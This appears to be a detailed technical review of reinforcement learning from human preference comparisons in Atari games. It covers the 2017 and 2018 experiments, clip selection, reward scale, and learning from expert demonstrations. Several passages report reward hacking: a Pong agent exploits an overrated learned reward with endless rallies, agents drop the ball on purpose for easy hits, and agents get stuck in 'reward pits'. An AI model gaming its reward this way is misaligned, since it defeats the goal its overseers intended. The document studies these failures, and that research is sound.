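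A long clip also makes it harder to find the event that earned the points. The label covers 312 steps instead of 25, and the network has to learn from other pairs which steps mattered. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used comparisons of whole episodes and suggests that this difficulty may have caused the noise in its results. Christiano and colleagues report that their short clips needed about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier work in which people compared whole episodes, but less than ten times as much human time.

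Theory gives reasons on both sides. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ segments and studies how fast an agent can learn from a yes-or-no answer for each. The bounds on its losses contain the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. The factor grows exponentially with segment length, $H/m$. When a segment's total reward is large, the answer is almost certain in advance and shows little about the exact amount. If the agent receives the segment's total as a number, the length hardly matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) confirmed both results in simulations with 1 to 24 segments per episode. The argument has less force for a sparse game, where even a long clip contains few points and its total stays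 small.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, derive a case for clips of medium length. They assume that a judge considers both the reward in a clip and what the agent is likely to earn afterwards, and that the second estimate can be wrong by up to $\nu$. If the judge watches $N$ steps in total, cut into clips of $k$ steps, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error in estimating the agent's performance is at most

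$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{k\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{k-1}\nu$$

As clips get longer, the first term grows because the same viewing time yields fewer clips, while the second term shrinks because the judge sees more and guesses less. With the usual Atari discount factor of 0.99, 79% of the judge's error remains with 25-step clips and 4% with 312-step clips. In a simulated running task, the researchers found that the best clip length increased with the total amount of play the judge could watch.

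### Choosing which pairs to show

Researchers can also choose clips more carefully instead of lengthening them. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed. Three reward models, trained on different samples of the labels, predicted the annotator's answer for each pair, and the annotator saw the pairs on which the predictions varied most. In the 60-second case, about 5.4% of candidates contain points, so a perfect selector could raise their share of the pairs shown to 54%, and the number of labels that involve points from 370 to about 3,700. With points five minutes apart, the share could reach 11%.

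Disagreement between models does not reliably find these pairs. Christiano and colleagues reported that using it made performance worse in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than random choice and dropped it. Mu and colleagues give a proof that may explain why. It assumes that each model's estimate of a clip's reward is correct on average but carries random noise of the same size. The formula that turns the difference between two sums into a probability is steepest where the sums are equal, with a slope of 0.25, and almost flat where they differ by 5, with a slope below 0.01. The same noise therefore causes far more disagreement about near-ties, so choosing pairs by disagreement selects those from which the network learns least. The proof does not cover events the models have never seen, on which they may disagree for better reasons than random noise.

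An alternative rule is to choose the pair with the greatest expected information gain:

$$H(\text{answer}) - \text{average over models of } H(\text{answer} \mid \text{model})$$

$H$ is the uncertainty about the answer in bits. The first term uses the models' combined prediction and the second uses each model's own. If every model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, as it should for a tie, both terms equal one bit and the gain is zero. If half the models give one clip a 100% chance and the other half give the other clip a 100% chance, the gain is one bit. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested information gain, disagreement and plain uncertainty with five kinds of reward model. Only information gain matched or beat random choice with all five.

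Their main tests do not settle the matter for rare points, because a program labelled the clips from dense rewards. These tests used 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each. In the recordings of real robots, each attempt had only one label, success or failure, so the researchers had to compare entire attempts, even with well-chosen pairs.

### The size of a reward

A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues point out that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. Two kinds of evidence could still reveal how large the difference is.

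A reward model can infer how much better one clip is than another from how often a judge picks the worse one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge prefers a clip that is better by 1 only 73% of the time, and one that is better by 10 almost always. The synthetic oracle never picks the worse clip, so training on its labels pushes the predictions for clips scoring 10 and 11 as far apart as those for clips scoring 10 and 100, until regularisation (the penalty that keeps a network's outputs and weights small) stops it.

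The other kind of evidence comes from pairs in which both clips contain points. If a clip worth 50 beats the clip worth 11 and loses to the one worth 100, that shows the larger rewards are not close together. If a clip with several small rewards beats a clip with one large reward, the large reward must be worth less than the small ones combined. There are about 2,200 pairs with points in both clips in the 2-second case, but only about five in the 60-second case. The other 365 or so labels that involve points in the 60-second case show only that scoring is better than not scoring.

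A comparison doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other, and this matters even in a game with frequent points. In Seaquest, the player earns a large bonus for bringing rescued divers to the surface. Ibarz and colleagues found that their reward models did not capture how much more this was worth than shooting enemies, and they gave this as one reason for the agent's low scores.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related limit for language models. Suppose model A answers one question better and model B answers another better. Two people can agree on the better answer to each question but disagree about which model is better overall, because they weigh the questions differently. Their comparisons are identical, so no method that uses only those comparisons can choose correctly for both people. Atari researchers are slightly better off, since they can compare clips from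 different situations. A label can show that surfacing with divers is better than shooting one fish, but not whether it is better than shooting twenty.

Giving the reward model numbers instead of comparisons would avoid the problem. Christiano and colleagues trained it on each clip's total reward, and in Atari neither numbers nor comparisons were consistently better. However, they had clipped the rewards, which left little more than each reward's sign, so their test does not show what the full reward sizes would have added.

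### Recent methods

Two recent approaches seem to address rare points, but the evidence for both comes from other problems.

Assmus and colleagues train the agent directly on comparisons of clips, without a reward model. They assume that a judge also values what comes after the clip, which could matter a great deal in a sparse game. Two clips without points would no longer be tied if one explorer was closer to the key. The method also recovers the size of the difference between two clips by collecting many judgements of the same pair and calculating the difference from the percentages. If 73% of the answers favour one clip, its total is higher by 1.

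The experiments made both of these things easy. The judge was a program that answered 50 times for each pair, and it used the reward the agent went on to earn in the recording as its estimate of the future. With 20-step clips and episodes of 1,000 steps, the settings imply about 11 million answers in one training run, compared with 6,800 in the largest Atari schedule. The researchers restrict the method to cases where feedback is easy to get. They tested it on three simulated robots and on making a language model's output less toxic, and none of these tasks has a sparse score.

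Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?*, represent rewards as a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. They assume that a few underlying factors explain most of the entries, with isolated exceptions. An algorithm can then fill in missing entries from known ones, much as a film service predicts ratings. When an estimate is too uncertain, the agent ignores it and explores.

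The paper's theory uses "sparse" differently, for rewards that the agent rarely observes, and expressly distinguishes these from rewards that are rarely above zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with access to the score observes its reward at every step, but that reward is almost always zero. Filling in missing rewards does not help an agent that has never seen a reward above zero.

Their Atari results also provide little evidence about feedback, because the agents trained on the games' own points. Over 26 games, the method reached a mean human-normalised score of 1.42 after 10 million steps, compared with 1.38 for Agent57, an agent built for exploration, and 1.25 for DrQ-v2, a standard agent that learns from images. The 95% intervals for the method and DrQ-v2 overlap (1.29 to 1.55 and 1.14 to 1.36). Shihab and colleagues report the largest gains in sparse games such as Montezuma's Revenge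 and Gravitar but give no scores for individual games, and neither of those two is in the commonly used set of 26. A separate test used comparisons that a program generated with added noise. The method predicted 89% of them correctly, compared with 82% for an existing preference-learning method, but the paper does not report how many of the pairs were ties.

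## The 2017 experiment: seven games learned from comparisons of short clips

Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons on BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the seven games that Mnih and colleagues had used in 2013. None is a hard game with sparse rewards, so the experiment mostly shows what comparisons can do when an agent can score points. Enduro was the exception, because the team's learning algorithm could not score any points in it.

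### Three processes at once

The experiment ran the agent's play, the labelling of clips and the training of the reward model in parallel, without pausing any part of this loop for the others.

The agent was A2C (advantage actor-critic), a version of A3C in which the parallel copies of the game update the policy together. There were 16 copies. Besides the policy, A2C learns an estimate $V(o)$ of how much reward the agent will collect from observation $o$ onwards. After every five steps it compares what happened with what it had expected. For the first action of the five, the comparison is

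$$A = \hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^4 \hat r_5 + \gamma^5 V(o_5) - V(o_0)$$

where $\hat r_1$ to $\hat r_5$ are the reward model's outputs, $o_0$ is the observation before the action and $o_5$ the one five steps later. If $A$ is positive, the action becomes more likely in that situation, and if it is negative, less likely. Five steps last a third of a second, so any later reward can affect the action only through the estimate $V$. A small bonus for unpredictable choices keeps the agent exploring. The researchers chose this type of algorithm because it copes well with a reward that keeps changing, as a learned reward does.

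The reward model rescaled the outputs of three networks to the same range and averaged them to produce the agent's reward. The researchers held back about 37% of the labels from each network to check whether it was memorising its training labels. When a network's loss on the held-back labels rose above 1.5 times its training loss, they strengthened the penalty on large weights, and when it fell below 1.1 times, they relaxed the penalty. The reward model also included the 10% allowance for random answers.

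The reward model trained on the 500 comparisons from the untrained agent before the agent started learning. Otherwise the agent might have followed an arbitrary reward into a bad policy from which it could not recover. After that the researchers asked for labels at a falling rate, roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{5}{T+5}$$

where $T$ is the number of millions of steps played. The rate halves after 5 million steps and drops to one eleventh by the end of a 50-million-step run. About three in ten of the later labels therefore arrive in the first tenth of training. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that it would keep up with the agent's changing play. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it no longer used anything it had learned from directly at the start.

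### The annotators

The human labels came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They first played the game for five minutes, since a short clip often does not show what a game is about. They also received a line or two describing good and bad play. For Enduro, good play meant passing as many cars as possible and not getting passed.

Raters were to judge a clip as definitely bad if it showed the agent dying, and as average play if it began just after a death. Judging only what happens in the clip helps the reward model, which takes only four frames at a time as input and could not learn a preference that depended on earlier events.

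An answer took three to five seconds on average, so 5,500 answers would take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The day of computing needed for a training run cost about $25. They argued that because the two costs were so close, reducing the number of labels further would save little.

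### Results by game

For each game, the researchers trained three agents on the true score and three on each amount of oracle labels, but only one on human labels. Ibarz and colleagues later listed rounded scores for the oracle-labelled agents in six of the games. For comparison, the last column of the table gives scores from *SLM Lab* (Keng, Graesser and Cvitkovic, 2019) for A2C trained on the true score for 10 million steps, a fifth as many as in the 2017 experiment.

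| Game | 3,300 oracle labels | 5,500 oracle labels | True score, shorter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,139 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 398 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19.6 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 13,590 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 1,684 |

With 3,300 labels, the agents in BeamRider and Pong matched or nearly matched the team's own agents trained on the true score. BeamRider's lead over the last column probably comes from the longer training. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, the agents learned more slowly but eventually got close. The extra 2,200 labels more than doubled the Q\*bert score.

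The Space Invaders and Breakout agents never matched agents trained on the true score, though the Space Invaders agent often passed the first level. For Breakout, Christiano and colleagues report a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels. This is higher than the figure Ibarz and colleagues list but far below what A2C achieves with the true score.

These results do not correspond to how often the games award points. Pong has the lowest measured scoring rate of these games but produced one of the two best results. Breakout and Space Invaders award points several times as often, and their results were among the worst. Once points come every few seconds, other features of a game seem to matter more. In Pong, points change only when the ball gets past the opponent or the agent, and both events are worth the same amount, so a reward model has little to learn.

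In most games, human labels did about as well as the oracle's or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 3,300 from the oracle. Christiano and colleagues suggest three causes for the gap: mistakes, disagreements between contractors who labelled the same run, and irregular working hours. When a contractor answers hundreds of questions in one sitting, all the labels come from the agent's play that day, and later behaviour goes unlabelled.

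In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours, the agent trained on human labels never completed the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. Ibarz and colleagues later found some support for this: the rewards from a model trained on human labels did not reflect whether the agent had coloured one tile or two within a clip. But the same model's rewards tracked the score well over longer stretches, so people's coarse judgement of clips may not fully explain the failure. In *Learning through human feedback*, a short account for general readers, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, naming Q\*bert and Breakout.

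In Seaquest, people may have taught the agent to value oxygen, which the oracle did not. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a video of an agent that learned this from human labels. The contractors' guide listed running out of air as very bad. The oracle reflected this only through its penalty at the end of a game, which was too small to make the agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues surface. The video comes without a score, so it does not show how much this helped.

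### Enduro: better labels or a weak learner?

In Enduro, the player drives a racing car and earns one point for each vehicle overtaken, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. The player therefore scores steadily when driving fast but earns nothing when driving too slowly to overtake.

Christiano and colleagues found that their agent learned nothing useful in this driving game from the true score or from oracle labels. They attributed this to poor exploration, because an agent driving at random rarely passes another car. The agent trained on human labels used the same learning algorithm but did far better, with results comparable to those of DQN.

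They explain this by reward shaping, meaning that the annotators rewarded progress towards overtaking as well as overtaking itself. Suppose the car accelerates towards a rival in one clip and crawls along the verge in another. It overtakes nothing in either clip, so the oracle's label is a tie. A person prefers the first clip, which raises the model's output for acceleration. The agent then learns to speed up and starts to pass cars, so later clips contain points.

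A reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues had similarly suspected that people judge a clip less by the reward it contains than by its value, which includes what is likely to happen next. The instructions for Enduro covered only passing and being passed, so the contractors apparently added the credit for getting closer on their own.

The experiment compares human and oracle labels for the same learner, so it is good evidence that the labels made the difference for that learner. It is weaker evidence about Enduro in general, because other learners don't need that help.

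| Learner | Trained on | Enduro score |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | True score | 0 |
| A2C | Oracle labels | 0 |
| A2C | Human labels | Comparable to DQN |
| A2C with a different advantage estimate | True score | 787 |
| DQN | True score | 437 |
| PPO | True score | 1,926 |
| DQN with later improvements | Oracle labels | 1,400 to 1,600 |

The true-score figures come from Keng and colleagues, and the oracle-label figures from Ibarz and colleagues. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an algorithm similar to A2C that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

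Other A2C programs also score zero on Enduro. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, lists 0 for A2C and 758 for PPO. A publicly available trained agent, *A2C Agent playing EnduroNoFrameskip-v4*, averages 0.00. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists −82.5 for A3C in a test where the agent takes over from positions that a human player had reached. The negative total suggests that the agent loses points when other cars pass it.

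Keng and colleagues tested two forms of A2C that explore in the same way, by drawing actions from learned probabilities, but calculate the advantage $A$ differently. The usual form adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps and uses $V$ to estimate the rewards after that. The other form, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), blends estimates based on different numbers of steps. That change alone raised the score from 0 to 787, and in Freeway from 0 to 31 crossings. Random driving must therefore pass cars often enough for a better learner to learn from, so poor exploration cannot be the whole reason for A2C's failure.

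Plain DQN scored 437 for Keng and colleagues, 348 in the comparison by Ostrovski and colleagues, and 476 in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent trained on human labels scored in that range, this result would mean that A2C gained more from a new advantage estimate than from 5,500 human judgements. The difference persists in the current version of the ALE. SLM Lab's *Atari Benchmark* lists 681 for A2C with GAE and 986 for PPO, both trained on the true score, in runs from February 2026 with sticky actions.

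A better learner can also learn from oracle labels. The agent of Ibarz and colleagues, which combined several improvements to DQN, scored about 1,400 with 3,400 labels and about 1,600 with 6,800. It learned to overtake even though the oracle gave no credit for catching up with another car. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports scores of 1,884 and 2,077 for two of the agent's improvements, tested separately on the true score.

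So the human advantage was real, but it existed only because the learner was weak. Neither team trained a DQN agent from scratch on human labels, so it isn't possible to work out how much of the advantage came from shaping and how much from the learner. Ibarz and colleagues did collect human labels for Enduro, and these did no better than the oracle's. But their agent had also watched an expert overtake cars, so it had less need of a reward for getting closer to them.

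There is also only one human-labelled run, and a single run can mislead. In the essay *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a programmer who rebuilt the experiment reports that settings that had worked on the simplest test task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, succeeded in only one of three repeats. Luck is a less likely explanation in Enduro, because A2C consistently scores zero there, but the gain could well have been larger or smaller in a second run.

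Some accounts from the time claimed more than this evidence supports. Leike and colleagues call the Enduro result superhuman, but the expert whose recordings Ibarz and colleagues used averaged 641 points, more than plain DQN scored in any of the three tests above. The result is therefore superhuman only when compared with a less skilled player. OpenAI wrote that feedback sometimes beats the normal reward because the human "shapes the reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward", but in Enduro the game's own reward was good enough for PPO and DQN.

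### Shaping without people

A reward model can add some shaping even when its labels come from an oracle. In simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 oracle labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model gives positive outputs to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward, which would let the agent learn from earlier signs of success. One reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying because an oracle's comparisons contain less information than the reward itself, and asked for a closer analysis. The conference version of the paper also mentions reward scale and the bonus for unpredictable actions as possible causes.

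A similar effect seems to occur in Atari. The notes to *learning from human preferences*, the code that accompanies the *Lessons Learned* essay, describe a reward model for Pong that appeared to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball, even though its labels came from the score, which does not change when the ball is hit. The programmer noticed this while watching a graph of the model's outputs and did not test whether it helped.

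This kind of shaping works only if the agent sometimes scores, because the reward model learns what usually comes before a point from clips that contain points. In Enduro, A2C's clips contained too few points for this learning to start, but a person could, from the first comparison, prefer clips showing behavior that leads to points.

### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues also repeated the Atari runs with parts of the method removed, using 5,500 oracle labels and usually three runs per game. They trained a single reward network instead of three, chose pairs of clips at random, dropped the penalty on large weights, and replaced the comparisons with each clip's total reward. They also tried collecting all the labels at the beginning and none during training, which was the most instructive change.

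In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of movements and added nothing to the true score.

Pong's scoring rates may explain this. The early labels describe an agent that plays almost at random and loses 36 of every 37 rallies. This version of the experiment used 5,000 early labels, which cover 250,000 steps, or about 4,200 rallies at 60 steps each. The agent would miss the ball in roughly 4,050 of those rallies and score in only about 110. The labels therefore contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little that winning is good. Long rallies hardly occur in the early clips, so the labels barely constrain the reward model's output for them.

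Leike and colleagues describe the same behaviour as reward hacking. When feedback stops early, the agent later reaches situations that no annotator has judged. The reward model sometimes overestimates their reward, and training then steers the agent towards the overrated situations. If labels kept arriving throughout training, an annotator would soon compare a clip of an endless rally with one that ends in a won point, and could correct the model.

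This problem can occur even in a game with a dense score. Pong's score changes every few seconds from the first minute, but the early clips don't show the agent winning points. When a beginner can't yet reach some of a game's important events, the timing of the labels matters as much as their number.

### Driving level with other cars

The researchers then taught an agent in Enduro to stay level with other cars, without passing them or letting them pass. The game's score does not measure this goal. The training took about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, less than a tenth of a standard run. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, using a written guide under which an empty road was also acceptable.

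In Enduro, the agent stayed almost exactly even with other moving cars for a substantial part of each game, but changes in the background confused it. The scenery changes during the race, and a reward model that reads pixels can score the same driving differently against a new background.

A2C had failed to learn overtaking from the score in the same game, yet it learned this seemingly more delicate task, probably because the annotators had something to judge in far more of the clips. Whenever another car is on the screen, the agent is usually closer to level with it in one clip than in the other, even if nobody overtakes anyone. Most of these pairs would have tied on score. How often a comparison is informative thus depends on the annotator's goal, and a goal that is visible at every moment can give dense feedback in a game where the agent rarely earns points.

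The hidden score cannot measure success at such a goal. An agent that drives perfectly level with other cars overtakes none of them and scores about zero, the same as one that presses buttons at random. Christiano and colleagues could therefore only describe the behaviour and publish a video.

The independent code in *learning from human preferences* reproduced the result in about two and a half hours. Collecting 500 comparisons of random driving took an hour, training the reward model on them took half an hour, and training the agent while collecting more comparisons took another hour. The programmer used one reward network instead of three, chose pairs at random and asked for labels at a constant rate, so the task does not need the original design's more elaborate parts. The reproduction also stopped each race before the weather changed, which avoided the confusion over backgrounds without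 solving it.

The programmer doubted how much the reward model had generalised. By the end of the session, the labels covered nearly every position another car could take on the road, so the network might have memorised which positions were good. A much simpler method, which ranks the labelled clips and gives each new moment the reward of the most similar clip, might have worked as well, but the programmer left that test to others.

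## The 2018 experiment: adding expert demonstrations and games with rare points

In all the 2017 games, a reasonably good learner could find points by starting from random play. Ibarz and colleagues wanted reward learning to work in games where random play earns almost no points. They saw two obstacles: an agent that explores at random shows the annotator too little variety for preferences to be informative, and comparisons yield little information per hour of human work. They therefore had the agent first imitate recordings of an expert playing, then improve using a reward learned from comparisons.

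The researchers kept six of the seven earlier games, dropped Space Invaders because they had no recordings of it, and added H.E.R.O., Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. All three additions are hard-exploration games in the 2016 classification, but only Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye have sparse scores.

### An agent that learns from recordings

The recordings and the learning algorithm came from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017). An expert game tester had played each of the nine games in the 2018 experiment between three and nine times. At 15 steps a second, the recordings last 12 minutes for Breakout, 20 for Montezuma's Revenge and 84 for Q\*bert.

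The algorithm, DQfD, extends DQN. For each observation $o$ and action $a$, a network estimates $Q(o,a)$, the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. To make it imitate, DQfD adds a margin loss on every recorded step:

$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(o,a) + m(a)\big] - Q(o,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action, and $m(a)$ is 0 for that action and 1 for every other. The loss is zero only when the network's estimate for the expert's action is at least 1 higher than its estimate for any other action. Suppose the expert climbs down a ladder, and the network's estimates are 2.0 for down, 1.7 for left and 0.4 for jump. Adding the margin raises left to 2.7, which is 0.7 more than down, so the loss is 0.7. Training then raises the estimate for down and lowers the one for left until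 the gap reaches 1.

Without the margin loss, the recordings would do little good. They show one action in each situation, so the estimates for the other 17 actions are arbitrary. Ordinary Q-learning updates each estimate towards the reward plus the highest estimate for the next situation, which will often be one of the arbitrary ones. Hester and colleagues found that removing the margin loss made the agent start with much lower scores and improve more slowly.

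DQfD also keeps the recordings permanently in the agent's memory, alongside the latest million steps of its own play, and trains on recorded steps out of proportion to their share of the memory. Instead of storing rewards there, Ibarz and colleagues had the current reward model calculate them each time the agent drew old steps to learn from, so corrections to the reward model also changed what the agent learned from those steps.

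### The order of training

A run went through five stages:

1. The agent trained on the recordings alone, while the untrained reward model supplied small random rewards.
2. It played, and the annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from that play.
3. The reward model trained on these labels.
4. The agent trained on the recordings again, this time with the learned reward.
5. It played for 50 million steps in 500 rounds, and after each round the researchers added labels and updated the reward model.

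The first clips came from an agent that already imitated an expert. The two stages of imitation address the problem that an untrained agent scores almost no points in its clips.

The full schedule had 6,800 labels, and three reduced ones had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. The researchers compared four set-ups: imitation without reward, comparisons without recordings, both together, and both with automatic labels added. For the automatic labels, they paired each of the 1,000 clips from stage 2 with a random clip of the expert and recorded a preference for the expert, without asking the annotator. They ran most experiments three times, with the synthetic oracle as annotator.

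### Scores in nine games

Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that random actions in that game earn a reward about once in half a million steps, which helps explain the failure there. The 6,800 labels cover at most 340,000 steps, so if the agent kept playing at random, the oracle would see less than one reward on average in the entire run.

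In H.E.R.O., more labels did not help unless the agent also had recordings. In Q\*bert, an agent with recordings and 1,133 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no recordings.

The table shows the averages for the full schedule. The imitation scores are from Hester and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the expert's actions. The last column gives the scores for DQfD trained on the games' own points.

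| Game | Expert | Imitation only | Comparisons only | Recordings, comparisons, automatic labels | Recordings and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| H.E.R.O. | 71,023 | 5,903 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
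| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained on the learned reward scored less than a tenth of the expert's points, but the learned reward accounts for little of the shortfall. DQfD fell 28,580 points short of the expert even with the true score, and replacing that score with a learned reward lowered the result by another 1,640. In H.E.R.O., which awards points far more often, DQfD scored well above the expert with the true score, and switching to the learned reward cut its result by two thirds. Once the agent had recordings, the loss from learning the reward no longer tracked how rare points were. It was largest in Seaquest and Breakout, where points are frequent.

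Ibarz and colleagues point out that these comparisons favour the true score, because an agent with access to it receives a reward at every step, while the oracle judged less than 1% of the steps. They expected DQfD to do very poorly if it received the true reward as rarely, but gave no figures for that test.

The agents beat the expert's average score in Pong, Enduro and Breakout. The researchers claim strictly superhuman play only in Pong and Enduro, and the expert was weak in both, with a best result of 0 in Pong. In Breakout, scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered tunnelling, a technique the expert never used. Tunnelling means opening a gap at the side of the wall and sending the ball through it to bounce among the bricks behind.

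According to the paper's abstract, its method beat imitation in seven of nine games, but the results section reports a win in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight. The amount of feedback may explain the difference, since the discussion gives the figure of seven for about 1,000 comparisons. In six games, comparisons improved on imitation under every schedule.

Just a fifth of the expert recordings, typically a single playthrough, significantly improved scores in the hard games, and half worked about as well as all of them. The expert's play took minutes, while the full set of labels took about nine hours. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. With recordings, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, even the worst game's score was higher, relative to the best result for that game, than the median game's score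 with 6,800 comparisons and no recordings.

Recordings can also hold an agent back. In Enduro the agent scored 1,600 without them and 1,200 with them, because the margin loss kept pushing it to imitate an expert it had surpassed. When the researchers phased out that loss during training, scores improved in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those two games the agent evidently needed the expert's example throughout training, even after it had learned to imitate. Hester and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an agent on the true score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, it used the recordings increasingly often as training went on.

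The 2018 agent used a different learning algorithm from the 2017 agent, which affects comparisons between their scores. Without recorded demonstrations, the 2018 agent scored 100 in Breakout, compared with 20 for the 2017 agent, but only 3,000 in BeamRider, compared with 10,000. More labels did not always raise its scores, which were higher with 3,400 labels than with 6,800 in both BeamRider and Q\*bert.

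### Private Eye and the automatic labels

In Private Eye, imitation alone did about as well as DQfD with the true score. Adding comparisons to the recordings made the agent play much worse unless the automatic labels were also included.

The rarity of points may explain this. Most comparisons in Private Eye are ties, so the oracle's labels leave the reward model's outputs for most scenes poorly determined. An agent that plays well by imitation could play much worse if it followed such a reward. The automatic labels contain no ties, and each ranks a scene from the expert's game above one from the agent's. On the full schedule, they outnumber the oracle's labels two to one when the reward model first trains. They give the agent a reason to stay close to the expert's route during the long stretches without points.

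Automatic labels are useful, but they provide a different kind of information from the oracle's because they don't depend on points. They may rank a clip of the expert walking down an empty street above one in which the agent catches someone. Ibarz and colleagues note the resemblance to generative adversarial imitation learning, a method in which one network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's and the agent earns reward by making the two indistinguishable. The later comparisons, drawn from the agent's own play, let it do better than a copy of the expert.

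Automatic labels also raised scores in H.E.R.O. and Montezuma's Revenge. They made little difference elsewhere, except in Breakout, where they lowered scores because the expert's clip was often not the better of the two. The researchers also asked for comparisons between two clips of the expert, to cover more of the game, but this made no difference.

The agent in Private Eye ended with 52,000 points, more than when it was trained on the true score. Nobody tested why, but a reward for resembling the expert at every moment may be easier to learn from than a few large scores, which in this game range from 10 to 25,000 points.

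### Where human labels did worse

Contractors replaced the oracle in one set-up, which used recordings and comparisons but no automatic labels. They had no experience with reinforcement learning and, as in 2017, were to judge only what happened in the clip. Their labels worked about as well as the oracle's in most games, but were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in BeamRider.

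In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the learned reward reflected this. As a result, the agent could sometimes earn more of that reward by dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers tried to shape the agent's behaviour by marking down clips in which the explorer died, although the game takes no points away for a death. The agent became passive. This was a sensible response to its reward, because deaths were common and points were rare, so an explorer who stood still avoided dying and gave up few points. In a game with frequent points, the labels against dying would have competed with many labels in favour of scoring.

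The contractors also tried to help the agent explore by favouring clips in which it seemed to be heading somewhere promising. Such labels had helped a weak learner succeed in Enduro a year earlier, but in the exploration games they created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

A small calculation shows how a pit forms. Suppose the reward model outputs 0.05 more for a scene near the key than for other scenes. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays there for good collects

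$$0.05 + 0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.99^2 \times 0.05 + \dots = \frac{0.05}{1-0.99} = 5$$

The annotator meant the preference to encourage the agent to go on, but its effect was to reward the agent for being at the spot. If taking the key brings a single reward of 1 and means leaving the spot, the agent gets more reward by staying.

There is a form of encouragement without this flaw. It gives each situation a potential $\Phi$, which rises as the goal gets nearer, and adds to the reward of each step

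$$\gamma\,\Phi(\text{next situation}) - \Phi(\text{current situation})$$

The agent gains reward when it approaches the key and loses the same amount when it backs away, so walking back and forth earns nothing overall. Michaud and colleagues cite the result that adding such a term to the reward doesn't change the best policy. But annotators who judge one pair of clips at a time can't make their preferences balance in this way.

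The problem was familiar from work in which people rate an agent's behaviour directly. According to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), treating such ratings as rewards often produces "positive reward cycles", and a rating is better understood as a comment on what the agent has just done. It is reasonable to praise a beginner for a first step towards the ladder, but problems arise when an algorithm treats that praise as a permanent reward for the step.

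In BeamRider, by contrast, human labels worked better than the oracle's. The researchers think this was probably because the contractors unintentionally shaped the reward. Such encouragement may be safer in a shooting game where the agent scores anyway. This evidence comes from one game, with one human-labelled run for each of two schedules, so the result could also be luck.

### Measuring the effect of mistakes

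Contractors also made plain errors. To find out how much of the damage came from these, Ibarz and colleagues had the oracle give wrong answers at several fixed rates, in the same set-up as the human runs. At the contractors' error rate of 5% to 10%, errors had a minor effect in most games but a significant one in Montezuma's Revenge.

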